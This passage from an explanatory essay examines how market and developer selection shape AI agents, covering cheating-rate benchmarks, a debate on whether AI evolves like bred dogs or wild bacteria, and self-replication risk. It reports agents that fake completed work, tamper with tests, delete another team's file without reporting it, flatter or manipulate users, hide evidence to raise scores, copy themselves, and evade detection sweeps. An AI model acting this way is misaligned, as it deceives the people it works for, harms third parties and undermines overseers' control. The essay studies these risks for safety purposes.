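These experiments show which tactics a score based on time would reward, but not that the companies selected their chatbots this way. Strong selection on session length does not seem to have produced the mix of tactics in the apps. If every tactic started with an equal share of replies, proportional selection on the seconds in the table would make the hint the most common tactic after one round and give it 62 percent of replies after three. In the apps, the hint made up 16 percent of replies, while the two least effective tactics made up more than half. The chatbots may instead have learned these tactics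 from fiction or from the people who write characters for the apps.

Real users may also respond differently from paid participants meeting a chatbot for the first time. On three of the apps, De Freitas and colleagues sampled randomly from the popular characters on display. Comparing these with unpopular characters on the same apps would test whether users' own choices favour clingy characters.

### Buyers who avoid unreliable agents

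Customers can also select against bad behaviour, as the higher intention to quit suggests. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, partly because of user feedback. Businesses have an even stronger reason to object when an agent deletes their files or falsely claims to have finished work.

Buyers now have more information for such choices. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

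Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 18.6 and 8.0 percent of runs. A buyer who chose by brand alone would miss most of this variation. The tracker also has scores for sycophancy and manipulative design, so a customer could in principle avoid models with the habits that ratings and session length seem to encourage.

Selection needs variation, and the tracker shows that agents vary widely in how often they cheat. It contains no sales or usage figures, so it can't show whether buyers act on these differences. Before such tests existed, buyers had to notice cheating themselves. Suppose a firm tries an agent on 20 tasks and checks two of them closely. If the agent cheats at the highest rate in the tracker, the firm has an 86 percent chance of catching it. At Neon's rate the chance is 15 percent, and at Astra's it is under 2 percent. Casual checking would remove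 the worst agents but hardly distinguish between the others.

Cheating that nobody catches counts as success. Suppose an honest agent completes 80 tasks in 100, while another completes 70 honestly and fakes 20 more. The second agent appears to have completed 90. If the buyer counts each fake it discovers only as a failure, it must catch more than half of them for the honest agent to score higher. If it also deducts four points for each one, catching more than a tenth is enough. A buyer that can't check much of the work can still favour honest agents by heavily penalising the cheating it finds.

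*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which suggest what users notice. About 43 percent describe agents that did more than the user had asked, and 17 percent describe destructive actions. Only 6 percent concern cheating on the measure of success, and 1 percent concern tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, a language model sorted them, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. Still, deleted files are easier to notice than a rigged test, so customers probably punish the two at very different rates.

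Dropping the offender may not remove the habit either. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it even when it was labeled as rejected.

### Why the records cannot isolate selection

None of these cases includes a neutral control. OpenAI's A/B tests can show that one version earns better ratings than another, but not how OpenAI's models would have developed if ratings had played no part in choosing between versions. To find that out, a company would have to choose at random among candidates that had all passed its safety checks, repeat this over many releases, and compare the results with a series chosen by ratings.

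The selection rules also change as people learn from the results. A simulation applies one rule for a thousand generations, whereas OpenAI revised its release rules within about a week of one bad update. Developers can also predict what customers will reward and build it in before any selection happens. A model may flatter users because of past ratings, a designer's guess about future ratings, or the text it was trained on.

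There are too few independent lineages to average out such differences. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from the same company share data, methods and staff, so the result is closer to two observations than to seven.

Finally, customers can select agents based only on what they see. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Its user would have seen a completed task and might have rated it highly, but the deletion harmed people who had no say in whether to keep the agent.

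## Arguments from biology about bred and wild AI

No company has run the controlled comparison that would isolate the effect of selection among its agents, so people often turn to biology to predict where that selection leads. They disagree about whether AI will evolve more like dogs, which breeders made tamer, or like bacteria, which doctors unintentionally made harder to kill by prescribing antibiotics.

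### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because economic and national competition will weaken safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues also list Ramsey and Tao (2026) among those who warn that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways.

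To support the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for selection and describes how people might gradually give up control. In his scenario, a company checks its AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without a mistake, it stops checking to save money, and later gives the AI vaguer goals and access to bank accounts. Companies that resist fall behind. Agents with weak rules also gain an advantage. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent forbidden to break the law can do, and more. But if it often misjudges when it would get caught, fines and lost customers could cancel the advantage.

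Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. A lion that kills cubs fathered by another male is selfish in this sense. This broad definition makes the second premise easier to accept but less informative. Hendrycks lists both being useful and only appearing useful as ways an agent can gain copies. Which one brings more copies depends on whether the people who choose agents can tell the difference.

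Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind altruism in nature, such as kinship and reciprocity, would make AI altruistic towards people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a case in which selection nevertheless favours some behaviour that benefits people. Such behaviour leaves an AI lineage with fewer copies in the short run, but it can strengthen people's capacity to support AI systems. A mixture of this aligned behaviour and self-directed behaviour can then grow faster in the long run than either alone, as with Brennan and colleagues' lineages.

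### Selection by people with a purpose

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. One is any selection that meets Lewontin's conditions, including a farmer's breeding. The other is blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors, and this is the source of the tendency towards selfishness. Many dog breeds became meek because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, a process that also meets Lewontin's conditions.

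Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build and release. Domestication does not guarantee safety, because what evolves depends on what the breeder wants. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

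AI companies borrow ideas from one another and redesign products from scratch, so lineages mix and traits can change in large leaps, unlike in most animals. This weakens the comparison with the slow evolution of species, but selection still occurs, because a company that borrows a rival's successful feature practices payoff-biased imitation.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and regulators set minimum standards. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because engineers poorly understand its inner workings. Another difference is that a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas the agent that deleted another team's file harmed somebody else.

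### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning from two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish between a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. One of their examples, which Boudry describes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra, although nobody selected for them.

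Müller and colleagues expect breeding AI to be riskier than breeding animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's news release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that animal breeders selected traits that did not affect people's control over reproduction, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode that control. AI would not need to be smarter than people to cause harm, since even the simple rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

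A population moves from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario when its members can copy themselves, the copies inherit differences that affect their survival, and people no longer decide which ones survive. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues suggest that deception could give an AI system leverage over people and so help it gain the ability to replicate. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into host computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. The studies support the first condition, but copying alone does not show that differences accumulate over many generations.

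Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", because imperfect control selects for agents that escape it. Suppose 1,000 rogue copies of an agent are running and 1 percent of them have a heritable trick for avoiding detection. A sweep deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and half of those with the trick. About 15 copies survive, and a third of them have the trick. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000 and defenders repeat the sweep, 96 percent of the new survivors have the trick. If the survivors cannot copy themselves, the second sweep leaves only about three copies. Imperfect deletion is therefore most dangerous when the population can regrow without human help.

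A breeder's safety test also differs from an antibiotic because it spares agents that behave well. If 80 of 100 agents are honest, 19 cheat openly and one cheats undetectably, a test that removes the open cheats raises the hidden cheat's share only from 1 to 1.2 percent. If hidden cheats then produced 10 percent more copies per generation than honest agents, they would need about 46 generations to become as common as them. With a 50 percent advantage, they would need about 11. The speed at which hidden cheating spreads depends on its advantage over honesty, which the comparison with antibiotics leaves out.

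### How the two sides answered each other

In July 2026 PNAS published a letter from Boudry, who agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. In the longer version of the letter's argument, Boudry classifies it as breeding because its agents gain descendants mainly by passing coding tests that people chose.

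Müller and colleagues also objected that nobody controls selection centrally when anyone can download and modify a model. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a common plan. Varied tastes should also make it less likely that all AI systems evolve towards the same selfish type. This is plausible for traits on which customers' preferences differ, but less so for traits that help an agent with almost any customer, such as hiding its mistakes.

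Selection can also act on a system several times. Müller and colleagues note that a developer may select for docility and a platform may then select for engagement. Suppose manipulative prompts make up 2 percent of a population after a developer's screening, and a platform then copies prompts in proportion to how long they keep users talking. If manipulative prompts keep users talking three times as long as other prompts, they will make up 62 percent of the population after four rounds of copying. Boudry replies that the platform is still a human breeder, and compares the harm to that of addictive cigarettes. This answers the claim that selection has become blind, but it is less helpful to an operator who wants to know whether the developer's screening will last.

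*Reply to Boudry* answers that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, yet would fail about 100 times in a million tasks. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected on behaviour and appearance for millennia without understanding genetics. That precedent also supports the concern about missed failures, because breeders working this way sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, as Boudry and Friederich themselves mention.

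Boudry is less convincing on deception, which can help a model get copied wherever a deceptive answer raises a score that determines copying. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that hid evidence of invented tool use reached the maximum score in this way. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works, but in such cases they do. Boudry also argues that deception lowers an AI system's chances because companies retrain models that deceive, but companies can respond only to the deception they detect.

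The two sides also differ on how much time selection needs. Boudry holds that a desire for self-preservation or dominance would require either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true of a complex drive that starts from nothing, but an existing behaviour can spread much faster. Under a top-half rule, for example, copies of one agent can fill 256 places in eight generations. Boudry himself explains deceptive output as something models learn from human writing. If so, the behaviour already exists, and selection only has to make it more common.

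Müller and colleagues say that regulators should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that such caution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If some escaped anyway, Boudry would expect a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Szathmáry, by contrast, warns in the HUN-REN release that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans.

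### Where markets fit

Boudry and Friederich observe that an AI system that planned its own improvements could escape human control without being subject to blind selection. Lo and Zhao call this agent-directed evolution and warn that such systems might improve faster than people can assess their safety. Planning would not make the process safe for people if the system's aims differed from theirs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep some control at first, because they will decide which systems receive computing power.

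| Case | What decides success | Who or what makes the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | The breeder's preferences | The breeder arranges matings |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tests that researchers chose | A program that researchers run |
| Market for AI agents | Many customers' choices, prices and regulations | Companies and users |
| Tierra | Competition for memory and processing time | The programs themselves |
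| AI that directs its own evolution | The AI system's own criteria | The AI system |

In a market, people make the copies, but often nobody has chosen the traits that spread. Darwin called this kind of intermediate case "unconscious selection", a term Boudry and Friederich mention in passing. It happens when people change a breed without intending to, by favouring certain animals. A customer who keeps the cheapest agent does not mean to breed inaccurate ones, but charging for tokens had that effect in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

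Control of the cut-off can also change hands without any agent escaping. A company that reviews every agent before copying it acts as a breeder. If it instead lets a program copy whichever agents earn the most, customers' spending sets the cut-off. The company still owns the computers and can stop the process, so the population is not wild, but nobody is looking for side effects. This resembles Hendrycks's account of how oversight gradually disappears, and it requires no selfish agent.

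*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that return to the wild, notes that domestication changed organisms through unintended effects as well as deliberate selection. Side effects are therefore not evidence that AI has left human control, and they need not involve selfishness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, and that the danger is therefore a sycophantic system that confirms people's unrealistic beliefs. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy fits that prediction better than it fits a drive for dominance.

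### Measuring what the analogies assume

Biology can suggest which relationships to look for in AI, but not how strong they are. A developer cannot learn from dogs' coats or cows' milk whether better coding agents are harder to control. Boudry points out that chess programs became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, while a coding agent may have access to passwords and other computers. Researchers could test the link between ability and control directly by giving agents of different ability the same instruction to stop and the same opportunity to evade it, then repeating the comparison as the agents improve.

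Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a related objection to the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. They argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model. It could measure how many copies an agent can start without approval, whether changes to one copy carry over to the next, and how many generations pass before a person reviews the result. An agent that rewrites its own instructions but cannot start another copy would score high on the second measure and zero on the first.
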